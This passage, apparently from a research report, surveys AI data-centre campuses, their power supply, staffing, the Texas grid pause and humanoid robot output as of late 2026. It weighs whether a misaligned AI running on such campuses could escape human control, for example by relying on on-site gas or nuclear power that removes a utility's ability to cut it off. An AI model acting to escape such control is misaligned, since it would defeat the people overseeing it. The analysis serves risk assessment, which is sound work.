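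Press reports of OpenAI's plans suggest that it will need far more computing by 2030. LeMagIT reported that the company had revenue of $13 billion in 2025 and was aiming for $280 billion a year within four years. At the end of 2025, its services ran on 1.9 gigawatts of server capacity. If revenue per gigawatt stayed the same, OpenAI would need about 41 gigawatts, which would cost about $1.2 trillion at $30 billion per gigawatt. This estimate is probably too high, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity and OpenAI may find ways to charge more for that work. Landlords and cloud companies would also pay much of the construction cost up front and recover it through rent. Even so, the plans depend heavily on revenue that OpenAI does not yet have.

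### Colossus 2 and three other campuses

The table compares the Stargate sites with four campuses built by other companies. All figures are in megawatts. The announced figures come from companies or developers, or from Epoch's account of their plans, and most are for total facility power. The other two columns are Epoch's estimates of IT power, except for the 618 megawatts that Oracle confirmed and the schedule for Ohio. The estimates date from July to November 2026.

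| Campus | Announced | Under construction | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1,200 | 0–206 | 618 confirmed, 824 estimated |
| Stargate Shackelford, Texas | 1,400 (IT power) | 1,400 | 0 |
| Stargate New Mexico | 2,200 | 1,750 | 0 |
| Stargate Milam, Texas | 1,200 | 857 | 0 |
| OpenAI and SB Energy, Ohio | 10,000 | first 800 due in 2028 | 0 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,500 | 285–585 | 946–1,246 |
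| Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 2,200 | 888 | 1,037 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 5,000 | 1,632 | 0 |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | – | 1,894 | 369 |

Colossus 2, in Memphis, belongs to Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now called SpaceXAI. On 17 January 2026 Musk posted that it was the first gigawatt training cluster in the world and promised 1.5 gigawatts by April. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* compared his post with satellite evidence. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site's capacity at 239 megawatts in January, 490 in April and 946 in June. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed 946 megawatts in early November, while a later copy of its overview page lists 1,246. Musk's claim was therefore about four times too high when he made it, but the site was close to a gigawatt five months later.

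Colossus 2 was also built unusually fast. Its owner started with an existing building and had the first 110,000 chips running within eight months of clearing the land beside it. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor now use the campus too. An AI developer can gain a huge amount of computing power this way, by signing a contract rather than building anything.

Amazon runs chips of its own design for Anthropic at New Carlisle. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) described the campus as fully operational in October 2025, but only seven of its 30 planned buildings were running then. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* put the capacity at 398 megawatts at that time and 1,037 megawatts a year later. The last 127 megawatts of the later figure are inferred from how long buildings usually take to start up once they have roofs.

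Hyperion has the largest gap between announced capacity and visible construction. Meta says the cluster will reach 5 gigawatts, but in *Meta Hyperion*, Epoch AI finds evidence for about a third of that at the Louisiana site and expects none of it to operate before 2028.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that the Fairwater campus would draw 3.3 gigawatts by late 2027. Microsoft has since redesigned much of the site, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now projects 2.263 gigawatts of IT power, or roughly 2.7 gigawatts in total, by the second quarter of 2028.

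Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* compares Stargate unfavourably with its competitors. Epoch's dates give a more mixed picture of speed. Stargate's first building at Abilene took 16 months from land clearing to operation. Amazon's first buildings at New Carlisle took about as long, Microsoft's first at Fairwater took 33 months, and Colossus 2 took half as long as Abilene.

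Adding up press releases would greatly overestimate how much has been built, but operating capacity is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months.

### How many AI workers a gigawatt could run

The number of AI workers a campus could run at once is a more useful measure of what an AI could do with it than its power capacity in megawatts. A worker here means a copy of an AI system that can do the job of one person working remotely.

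Nobody knows how much computing power such a worker would need. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) suggests assuming, for thought experiments, that each would need the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip the industry uses as a yardstick. In practice, a large model runs across many chips and serves many users at once, so one chip per worker is an average.

Each building at Abilene has about 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which together do as much computing as 127,000 H100s. Epoch puts a building's IT power at 103 megawatts and its total facility power at 147 megawatts.

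- IT power per Blackwell chip: 103 MW ÷ 50,000 = 2.06 kW. This includes the chip's share of the server and network.
- Total power per Blackwell chip: 147 MW ÷ 50,000 = 2.94 kW. This adds cooling and other overhead.
- H100s matched by one Blackwell chip: 127,000 ÷ 50,000 = 2.54.
- Total power per H100's worth of computing: 2.94 kW ÷ 2.54 = 1.16 kW.
- Workers per gigawatt: 1,000,000 kW ÷ 1.16 kW ≈ 860,000.

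The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption about the campus | One H100 per worker | Ten H100s per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GW of total facility power, all chips busy | 860,000 | 86,000 |
| The same, with chips busy 70% of the time | 600,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 GW of IT power, all chips busy | 1.2 million | 120,000 |
| 1 GW of total facility power, using actual H100s | 590,000 | 59,000 |

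The 70% comes from Epoch's observation that data centres typically draw 60–80% of their power capacity on average. Power draw is only a rough guide to how busy the chips are. The last row starts from the H100's rated 700 watts, multiplied by 1.74 for the server and network and by 1.4 for cooling.

AI workers can also work all 168 hours of the week. If 860,000 of them did so at human speed, they would put in as many hours as 3.6 million people on a 40-hour week. The table doesn't account for the possibility that they might work much faster than people or need frequent correction.

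Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies looks high against these figures. Epoch estimates that by the end of 2025 the world's chipmakers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s. Those chips could run 20 million copies if each needed one H100, or 2 million if each needed ten. Running hundreds of millions may become possible, but it would take far more chips than the campuses built so far contain, or much more efficient AI systems.

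Even so, a misaligned AI that gained the use of one large campus could run about as many copies of itself as a big city has workers. Tens of thousands of copies, the low end of the table, could still write software, study their own weaknesses, run companies and correspond with many people at once.

The AI copies would have no direct means of acting on the physical world. Software can control a campus's pumps and fans, but it cannot replace a broken pump. Outside the buildings, the copies would have to work through people or take over existing machines. Epoch also argues that, even with a large number of brilliant AI workers, the time needed to produce a given technology would depend on how hard it is to develop. Hardly anyone has tried to work this out for specific technologies.

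### The people who build and run a campus

OpenAI expects the 10-gigawatt Ohio campus to create 35,000 construction jobs and 2,500 long-term maintenance jobs, or about 3,500 and 250 per gigawatt. Abilene seems to have needed more construction workers for its size. Its construction workforce peaked at over 6,400 for 1.2 gigawatts, according to gentic.news, a much weaker source.

The permanent staff do fairly ordinary technical work. Technicians replace failed servers, power supplies and cables, and check the cooling pipes for leaks. Electricians and mechanics maintain the switchgear, pumps, fans and generators. When a new generation of chips arrives, crews take out the old racks and install the new ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects this to happen repeatedly at the Ohio site.

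Equipment problems can quickly shut down a campus. Tom's Hardware reported that winter weather at Abilene disrupted the liquid cooling and took several buildings offline for days. An AI without human repair crews would have needed robots to repair the cooling.

Some data centres have used robotic arms for decades to fetch and load data tapes in storage libraries, but these arms repeat a few movements inside a frame designed for them. Finding a leak behind a crowded rack is much less predictable. OpenAI's figure of 2,500 maintenance jobs suggests that it is planning for human staff well into the 2030s, although companies that want local support for a project have a reason to overstate how many jobs it will create.

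Owners would save relatively little on wages by automating maintenance. If each worker cost $150,000 a year, the 250 people maintaining a one-gigawatt campus would cost under $40 million a year, about 0.1% of what the campus cost to build. A company might still buy robots if they made repairs faster, since idle chips are very expensive, or if it could not find enough technicians. But the usual commercial reason for automation, saving on labour, is weak here, which counts against the premise that ordinary investment will automate every job an AI needs done.

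It is less clear how much power this gives people. A few hundred technicians could halt a gigawatt campus by refusing to work, but because they are so few, an AI's owners, or an AI with its own money, could pay them well or replace them with other people. The builders are harder to do without, because an AI that wanted more campuses would need thousands of them at every site.

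## Power plants and dedicated electricity deals

A one-gigawatt campus running at an average of 70% of capacity uses about 6 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, roughly as much as 600,000 American homes. People who expect a misaligned AI to be stopped in time assume that this supply could be cut off. But technology companies now buy the output of entire nuclear plants and generate power from gas beside their data centres, which might leave the public unable to cut it off.

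The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, up 17% in a year. It projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of all electricity demand. The IEA's World Energy Outlook, published in November 2026, raises the 2030 figure to 1,000 TWh. AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The IEA also tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite and puts their capacity at 17 gigawatts in September 2026. Epoch AI has a similar figure of 15.7 gigawatts for 99 sites, though the two may not measure capacity in the same way.

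Fossil fuels will supply most of the new electricity in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish report on the Outlook, says the IEA expects gas to supply about 60% of American data-centre power by 2030, and coal to supply about half of the power for China's AI data centres.

### Three ways to power a campus

A campus usually gets its power through a grid connection. The developer asks the grid operator for a certain number of megawatts, and engineers study whether the existing lines and power stations can carry the extra load. If they can't, somebody has to build new lines first. Once connected, the campus buys electricity like any other large customer.

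A company can also sign a contract to buy electricity from a specific power plant, often for 20 years. The plant gets a guaranteed buyer, and the company gets a predictable price and can say where its power comes from. The electricity usually travels over the public grid, and the plant may be a long way from the data centre. A few campuses are next to the plant that supplies them.

The third way is on-site generation, in which the campus makes its own electricity, usually by burning gas, and uses it without sending it through the grid.

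Getting power from the grid is slow because of the queues to connect. Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of power plants, storage and large users are waiting for a connection, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). Texas alone has requests for 474 gigawatts, on a grid whose record demand is a little over 90 gigawatts. Much of that is speculative, since developers apply in several places and build in one, but a company with a real project still has to wait behind the speculative ones. Webb (2026) reported in *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* that the first group of projects to win approval in Texas could take most of the power available until 2032. Later groups may have to wait years for new transmission lines. OpenAI's first building at Abilene took only 16 months, so a wait of several years for electricity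 could easily be the longest part of a project.

When grid connections are slow, an old power plant is valuable because it already has transmission lines. Restarting it can add electricity without the wait for a new transmission corridor, and a data centre next door may need very little new grid infrastructure. On-site gas generation can avoid the grid connection queue altogether. When xAI opened its first Memphis data centre in 2024, it ran on mobile gas turbines while it waited for more grid power.

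Generating power on site has serious drawbacks. An AI data centre's load can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, as thousands of chips start or finish a step of work together. A large grid absorbs such swings much more easily than a small private plant. The IEA calculates that a campus relying on its own gas plant has to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it needs, and it also needs batteries. Most developers still prefer the grid. The agency expects data centres to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas capacity by 2030, mostly in the United States. Over roughly the same period, it expects the world to add about 120 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, according to TechRadar's *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids*. Even at the high end, on-site gas would power less than a quarter of the new capacity.

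### Which deals deliver power now

The best-known contract with a named plant is Microsoft's 20-year deal to buy power from Constellation Energy, which is restarting Unit 1 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Constellation closed the unit in 2019 and has renamed it the Crane Clean Energy Center. (The 1979 accident happened in Unit 2.) Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* puts the cost of the restart at $1.6 billion, of which the US Department of Energy has lent $1 billion. Neither company has published the price of the power, but analysts estimated in 2024 that it was at least $100 per megawatt-hour, well above the wholesale price at the time.

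Crane is not generating electricity yet. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reported in September that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had found no significant environmental impact, but Constellation still needs the commission's permission to load fuel. Constellation aims to produce electricity before the end of 2027, according to Acharya's *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval* (2026). Crane also had to reconnect to the grid, and federal regulators let Constellation transfer 760 megawatts of connection rights to it from a plant in Philadelphia, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026).

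| Buyer and source | Capacity | Price, where known | Planned start | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Crane (Pennsylvania) | 835 MW | unpublished | 2027 | reactor shut, restart work under way |
| Google, Duane Arnold (Iowa) | 615 MW | unpublished | 2029 | reactor shut, restart work under way |
| Amazon, Talen's Susquehanna plant (Pennsylvania) | up to 1,920 MW | about $18 billion to 2042 | supply rises to the full amount by 2032 | reactors running |
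| Meta, Clinton (Illinois) | 1,121 MW | unpublished | June 2027 | reactor running, contract yet to start |
| Meta, Vistra's Perry and Davis-Besse plants (Ohio) | 2,176 MW, plus 433 MW from upgrades, some at a third plant | unpublished | late 2026, upgrades by 2034 | reactors running, upgrades on paper |
| Meta, TerraPower reactors | up to 2,800 MW | unpublished | 2032–2035 | on paper |
| Meta, Oklo reactors (Ohio) | up to 1,200 MW | unpublished | from 2030 | on paper |

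The Amazon and Meta terms are those the companies announced in June 2025 and January 2026. Excluding upgrades, these contracts cover about 5.2 gigawatts from reactors that already run and 1.45 gigawatts from reactors that are still shut. Buying power from running reactors doesn't increase the electricity supply, which grows only through the restarts, upgrades and new plants. Susquehanna, for example, was supplying homes and factories in Pennsylvania long before Amazon arrived, and when Amazon takes its output, other customers need power from somewhere else.

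According to Business Standard's *US to revive 3 shuttered nuclear plants to meet rising electricity demand*, no commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after its owner began decommissioning it. The first may be Palisades in Michigan, which was loading fuel in August 2026 and could produce 800 megawatts from about March 2027. It is the only one of the three American restarts without a contract with a large technology company.

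Small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build in factories and assemble on site, are much further off. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* counts 45 gigawatts of agreements between data-centre operators and small-reactor projects, up from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024. All the agreements are conditional, and a buyer owes little or nothing if the developer fails to get a licence or finish the plant. For now, they show that technology companies want the reactors and help developers raise money.

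Gas already powers chips at Meta's Prometheus site. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) lists an off-grid gas plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft among the Texas projects that are actually going ahead. Companies also use fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction rather than by burning it. In early 2025, the manufacturer Bloom Energy had about 75 megawatts of fuel cells running at Equinix's data centres. The utility American Electric Power agreed in 2024 to buy up to a gigawatt more, mainly for data centres.

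Plans for gas plants far exceed what companies have begun to build. In August 2026, the IEA counted about 180 gigawatts of proposed American gas plants linked to data centres, nearly as much as all the gas capacity in the European Union. In an earlier satellite survey of on-site gas projects, it found that only about a fifth had started clearing land or building.

### Whether dedicated power removes a human lever

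Most of these deals leave utilities able to cut off the data centres. Even if Microsoft pays for Crane's output, the electricity still flows through lines that a utility controls, and the utility could disconnect a Microsoft data centre whatever the contract said. In Texas, Kern reports, a 2025 law called Senate Bill 6 requires large new users to accept being cut off during a grid emergency as a condition of connecting to the grid. The law is meant for power shortages, but the same switches would work just as well for cutting power to a dangerous AI.

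If a campus runs entirely on its own turbines, no utility can cut its power. A campus with both turbines and a grid connection may be the hardest to switch off, because people would have to cut both. On-site generation therefore removes one way to shut a campus down, but how much that matters depends on what else the plant needs from people.

A campus with gas turbines and no grid connection needs a continuous supply of gas from a pipeline, because it normally stores none on site. The pipeline depends on compressor stations to keep the pressure up, and on wells and processing plants with their own crews. If the compressors stopped, the gas left in the pipe might last some hours, perhaps a day. Diesel generators, if there were enough of them, could then power the campus for another day or two, since operators usually keep about that much fuel.

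The turbines need fewer people. Their control systems adjust them automatically, and many companies run small gas plants from a control room in another city. A turbine might run for days or weeks with nobody on site before it shut itself down and somebody had to check a clogged filter or a faulty sensor. Other units could then take over, since these sites need spare capacity. The hottest parts of a turbine wear out fastest, and owners usually have them inspected after 8,000 to 25,000 hours, or about one to three years of continuous running.

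Withholding fuel deliveries would not quickly stop a nuclear plant like the one beside Amazon's campus at Susquehanna, because the fuel is already inside the reactor and crews replace part of it only every 18 to 24 months. But such a plant employs several hundred people, and American rules require licensed operators in the control room at all times. The plant's protection systems are built to shut the reactor down when something goes wrong, and small faults are common. In many reactors, including Crane's, operators also have to keep adjusting the chemistry of the cooling water as the fuel burns, or the output falls. Without staff, a reactor would probably stop within days.

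A nuclear reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so pumps have to keep cooling it. The pumps run on grid power or on emergency diesel generators with about a week's fuel. An AI that drove away the plant's staff would soon have a damaged reactor next to its chips. Refuelling also requires a thousand or more outside workers and fuel that only a few factories make.

| What stops | Gas turbines, no grid connection | Nuclear plant beside the campus |
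|---|---|---|
| Fuel deliveries | hours to a day, then a day or two on diesel | until the next refuelling, at most 18–24 months |
| Operators | days to weeks | hours to days |
| Spare parts and repair crews | weeks to months at full output | weeks to months, sometimes until refuelling |
| All of these together | one to three days | hours to days |

These times are rough estimates based on normal practice at such plants, and one badly timed fault could shorten any of them. They suggest that neither kind of plant would power a campus for long after people left. Dedicated power therefore falls far short of what Cotra means by self-sufficiency.

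A dedicated gas plant may still weaken human control in a less dramatic way. The people who run a gas plant do much of their work at screens, so a company might give that job to an AI that is good at remote work to save money. The campus would still depend on the thousands of pipeline workers who keep gas moving to many customers. They could stop the campus by closing a valve, but they would have to know that something was wrong and agree to act. A grid operator is better placed to stop a campus because it monitors large users individually and has the authority to disconnect them.

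If there were no people to run power plants, solar panels with batteries would be the best source of power. They need no fuel, and their output would decline over years as dust built up and electronics failed. However, a large campus would need an enormous area of panels and enough storage to last through the night and cloudy weeks. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030, but mainly to smooth out sudden swings in their load.

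### Turbine shortages and the Texas pause

People have ordinary reasons to obstruct AI's physical infrastructure as well as to pay for it, and they increasingly obstructed it in 2026.

A shortage of turbines is part of what holds up new gas plants. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and few companies can make the largest ones. The IEA doubts that on-site gas will always get a data centre running sooner than a grid connection would, because the developer may have to wait for turbines instead. Higher prices give manufacturers a reason to expand, but expanding takes years, and some will hesitate in case the boom ends first.

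Texas is the clearest political case. It was on course to overtake Virginia as the world's largest data-centre market. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott, who had courted the industry and was facing a close election, ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to join the main Texas grid. The audit covered each developer's owners, tax breaks, electricity, water and effects on neighbours (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). No project could move forward until the audit was complete.

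In practice the order was narrower than that. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, responded the same day by pausing its study of the first group of large projects, known as Batch Zero. It also stopped giving permission to switch on data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. Projects between 25 and 75 megawatts had to answer questions too, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), which concluded that the directive was not a moratorium on development. Linklaters' *usa texas hits pause on new data center grid connections* noted that data centres already operating were exempt. The Texas Tribune's *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (2026) added that sites with their own power could bypass the grid, and that the order did not reach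 places outside ERCOT's territory, such as El Paso, where companies were building several large data centres.

Abbott partly closed those gaps on 21 September. He told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres until the audit was finished, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). A company that burns gas on site needs an air permit, so this second pause could catch projects that had avoided the first. However, it was doubtful that the pause had much effect. Kern cites two campaign groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, which reported that within days the regulator had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired projects meant to supply data centres. Abbott's press secretary said no permits had been approved.

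The permit pause lasted eight weeks. The regulator resumed normal permitting on 16 November, before ERCOT had published its findings. The first data-centre permit afterwards appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project at Starbase. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause, although some news stories had said the whole freeze was over. ERCOT's reports are due by 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners plan to discuss them a week later.

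The audit has made the queue easier to interpret. In September ERCOT provisionally placed 204 projects, totalling 66.4 gigawatts, in its top category and 158 projects, totalling 127.9 gigawatts, in a second category that needs further study. It left 373 projects, totalling 302.2 gigawatts, out of Batch Zero. The top category alone would add demand equal to almost three-quarters of the state's record.

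### Whether opposition stops projects or moves them

Local opposition to data centres is now broad. Voters in 10 states considered 41 ballot measures on the industry in November and chose to restrict it in all but one, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026). In a Gallup poll in May, seven in ten Americans disapproved of building data centres in their communities. New York's governor ordered a one-year pause on the largest projects. Loudoun County, Virginia, has the densest cluster of data centres in the world, and its board voted in September to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

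Campaigners have got some projects cancelled. Data Center Watch, a research group that tracks local opposition, counted $18 billion of American projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. These sums are small compared with the more than $400 billion the largest technology companies invested in 2025, though the count predates most of the recent restrictions.

Some projects continue after a local government rejects them. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large data centre. Annexation would have given the project city water. The developer kept the site, switched to a cooling system that needed less water, and pursued an electricity contract. Local governments can also face lawsuits. Hill County in Texas approved the state's first county moratorium on data centres in May 2026 and withdrew it a month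 later, after a developer sued for $100 million.

Projects already under way are the hardest to stop. Michael Webber, a former deputy director of the Energy Institute at the University of Texas at Austin, told Texas Public Radio that everything under construction would continue, because halting a half-built project is difficult and expensive. Gina Hinojosa beat Abbott in November after promising a moratorium on new data centres. According to *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*, in Energy News Beat, she has since said she doesn't think she can stop projects the state has already approved. A strict moratorium in 2027 might therefore have little effect on operating capacity until 2028 or later.

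Delay also favours the largest companies. An investor told Webb that big, well-financed projects could wait out the Texas pause. A lawyer in the same article said that smaller developers could not afford to keep their financing in place that long. One had already asked the lawyer whether it could still recover its fee of $50,000 per megawatt. If small developers drop out, the hyperscalers can take their sites and their places in the queue, which concentrates ownership of the physical infrastructure.

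A company that meets a county ban can look for land in another county, state or country, but moving doesn't solve a worldwide shortage of turbines, because a site in Norway or Malaysia would need equipment from the same few manufacturers. Shortages therefore limit how much the industry can build in a given year, while local bans mostly affect where. Bans could also limit the total if they spread until few places have both spare power and willing neighbours. The IEA already finds that planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support.

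The Texas pause offers some encouragement to people worried about a misaligned AI, because a letter from Governor Abbott stopped new grid connections within a day and nobody had to prove anything about an AI system's goals. But Abbott's conditions concerned electricity bills, water and neighbours, and a rich company can meet them by spending more. He also wants a law that encourages data centres to bring their own generation. That would protect households from higher bills, but a similar letter to ERCOT would not affect a campus that used its own plant to stay off the grid.

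## Humanoid robots: investment, output and ability

People still have to repair the turbines, cooling pumps and servers, whether a campus buys its electricity or makes its own. The third premise of the reply is true only if ordinary investment leads to robots that can replace those people.

Factories already install more than half a million industrial robots a year, but most are arms bolted to the floor that repeat set movements. A humanoid robot is a general-purpose machine with a roughly human shape, meant to work in places designed for people and use the same tools. Companies that bought large numbers of humanoids for maintenance and factory work would be replacing the workers an AI would otherwise depend on. Some dangers would require far fewer robots. Coefficient Giving suggests that a robotic system able to run a biology laboratory on its own could pose a catastrophic risk.

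### Shipments by maker

Humanoid makers shipped more than 22,000 robots in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) puts third-quarter shipments at another 16,000 and the nine-month total at over 38,000. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 for the whole year.

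| Maker | 2025 | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot (China) | 5,168 | 9,700 | about 4,600 |
| Unitree (China) | over 5,000 | over 7,000 | about 4,200 |
| UBTech (China) | over 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 3,200 |
| Galbot (China) | over 1,000 | over 1,100 | about 800 |
| Tesla, Figure, Agility (US) | 150–500 each | fewer than 600 for all non-Chinese makers | – |

The third-quarter figures are Counterpoint's total multiplied by the market shares in ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). The upper limit for non-Chinese makers comes from a rival count by Smart Analytics Global, which counted 19,100 shipments in the first half of the year, more than 97% of them by Chinese makers, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).

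Counts of humanoid robots for 2025 vary widely. Ngo (2026), in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*, cites an estimate of about 13,000 worldwide from the research firm Omdia. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a higher figure, and a Chinese industry alliance cited by CNMRA counted about 20,000 from Chinese companies alone. Part of the difference probably comes from what each source counts as a humanoid, since some makers put a human-like upper body on wheels.

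Capacity and orders are much larger than shipments. Agility said in 2023 that its new factory would be able to build 10,000 robots a year, and in 2025 Figure announced a factory for up to 12,000. Neither shipped more than about 500 in 2025. The Norwegian-American company 1X began taking deposits for a home robot in October 2025, and later agreed to supply up to 10,000 robots by 2030 to companies owned by EQT, one of its investors. 1X is not among Counterpoint's five largest makers in 2026. UBTech has raised its 2026 target for the Walker S, its factory robot, from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000, but much of its sudden growth in the third quarter came from a different product, a lifelike robot for reception desks and exhibitions.

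### What buyers pay and what they use the robots for

Unitree's humanoids sold for an average of 167,600 yuan (about $24,000) in the first nine months of 2025, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026). The average has probably fallen since. Unitree shipped about twice as many humanoids in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025, but its revenue for those nine months, which includes robot dogs, was only 56% higher than a year earlier. Unitree's child-sized G1 costs around $13,500. AgiBot took in about $294 million in the first half of 2026, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026). That is at most about $30,000 per robot shipped.

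Few of these robots do the kind of work an AI would need. In Counterpoint Research's count for the first half of 2026, over 60% went to entertainment, research or the production of training data. Another 19% greeted or guided visitors or served in shops. Only 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, together about 4,000 robots worldwide. According to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*, universities and research institutions are the main buyers of Unitree's humanoids.

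Smart Analytics Global, by contrast, classed more than 70% of shipments as industrial and commercial. The two counts may be compatible, because a company that rents out dancing robots is a commercial customer. Those robots do not replace the workers who keep a power plant running.

Humanoid robot makers gained more paying customers in the third quarter, mostly in services. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in China's Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026, and Galbot's robots now work routinely in pharmacies. According to ITHome, Counterpoint's analyst Ethan Qi still described factory and warehouse robots as proofs of concept and expected clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

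### Tesla's targets and output

Tesla has the most ambitious public plans for humanoids. In January 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that the company planned to build about 10,000 Optimus robots that year and would build at least several thousand. Tesla fell far short of that by either of two estimates. Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026) puts Tesla in a group of makers that each shipped 150 to 500 robots. Counterpoint gave Tesla about 5% of the market, according to Gizmochina (2026), or roughly 800 robots.

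| Tesla's target | When stated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| several thousand robots in 2025 | January 2025 | roughly 150–800 |
| production line running before the end of 2026 | October 2025 | started by October 2026 |
| over 1,000 a week by the end of 2026 (reported internal goal) | reported October 2026 | no output figure with the October results |
| 20,000 a week by the end of 2027 | October 2026 | not yet due |
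| deliveries to other companies at the end of 2027 | October 2026 | not yet due |

Tesla has a production line for its Optimus robot in Fremont, California. Longport's notes on Tesla's October 2025 results described the line as a replacement for an earlier plan to start mass production that year. Tesla then stopped making two car models to free the space. In October 2026 it reported its first "production-quality" robots but gave neither a number nor a price, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reports the target of 20,000 robots a week.

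Even if production started successfully, the robots would supply little labour at first. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that 10,000 to 20,000 robots will practise tasks to generate training data. At 1,000 a week, Tesla would need 10 to 20 weeks to build those. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Putting ‘Cart Before Monkey’ With Optimus AI Hype* reports that Musk, asked in January how many Optimus robots worked in Tesla's factories, said only that the robot was still in research and development and had done some basic tasks.

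Tesla also has to create much of its supply chain. Carmakers can buy wheels and windscreens from existing suppliers, but Musk said on a July investor call, transcribed by AllMind, that nothing similar existed for Optimus. Chinese export curbs on motor magnets, a problem Musk first raised in 2025, also delayed the programme by two or three months. "We had robots with no arms," he said, according to Teslarati's *Why Elon Musk’s target date for buying an Optimus robot is harder*. A government that controls the supply of magnets can slow robot production in another country, at least until new suppliers open.

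### Investment and fears of a bubble

Investors have put large sums into individual robot makers. Figure raised $675 million in February 2024 and more than $1 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $39 billion. Unitree's share sale in Shanghai in August 2026 was expected to raise 6.1 billion yuan, or about $890 million, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Unitree had originally planned a smaller sale, with about 85% of the money going to research and development and the rest to a factory. Tesla expected to spend over $25 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from about $8.5 billion in 2025, but that total covers self-driving taxis and other hardware as well as humanoid robots.

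These sums are tiny next to spending on data centres. If makers ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026 at $30,000 each, buyers will spend $1.5 billion. The four hyperscalers are on course for roughly $745 billion of capital spending that year, or about $1.5 billion every 18 hours. Even if all of Tesla's capital spending went on robots, it would be about 3% of the hyperscalers' total.

Investors may already be funding more humanoid production than customers will buy. In November 2025 Li Chao, a spokeswoman for China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned of a bubble. More than 150 Chinese companies were making humanoids, and over half were start-ups or newcomers from other industries. She wanted to prevent large numbers of near-identical products from crowding out research. A year later, Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid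 revenue growth* (2026) still counted more than 140 makers.

Unitree's shares fell by more than half from their peak after the August listing, and its profit excluding one-off items fell 19% in the first nine months of the year, according to Global Times' *Unitree's post-IPO results show strong revenue growth* (2026). The company was still profitable, and part of the fall in profit came from nearly tripling its research spending. If the sector crashed, universities would probably keep buying cheap robots. The expensive attempts to make robots useful in factories, which matter more for the third premise, would be harder to fund.

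### How software controls a robot

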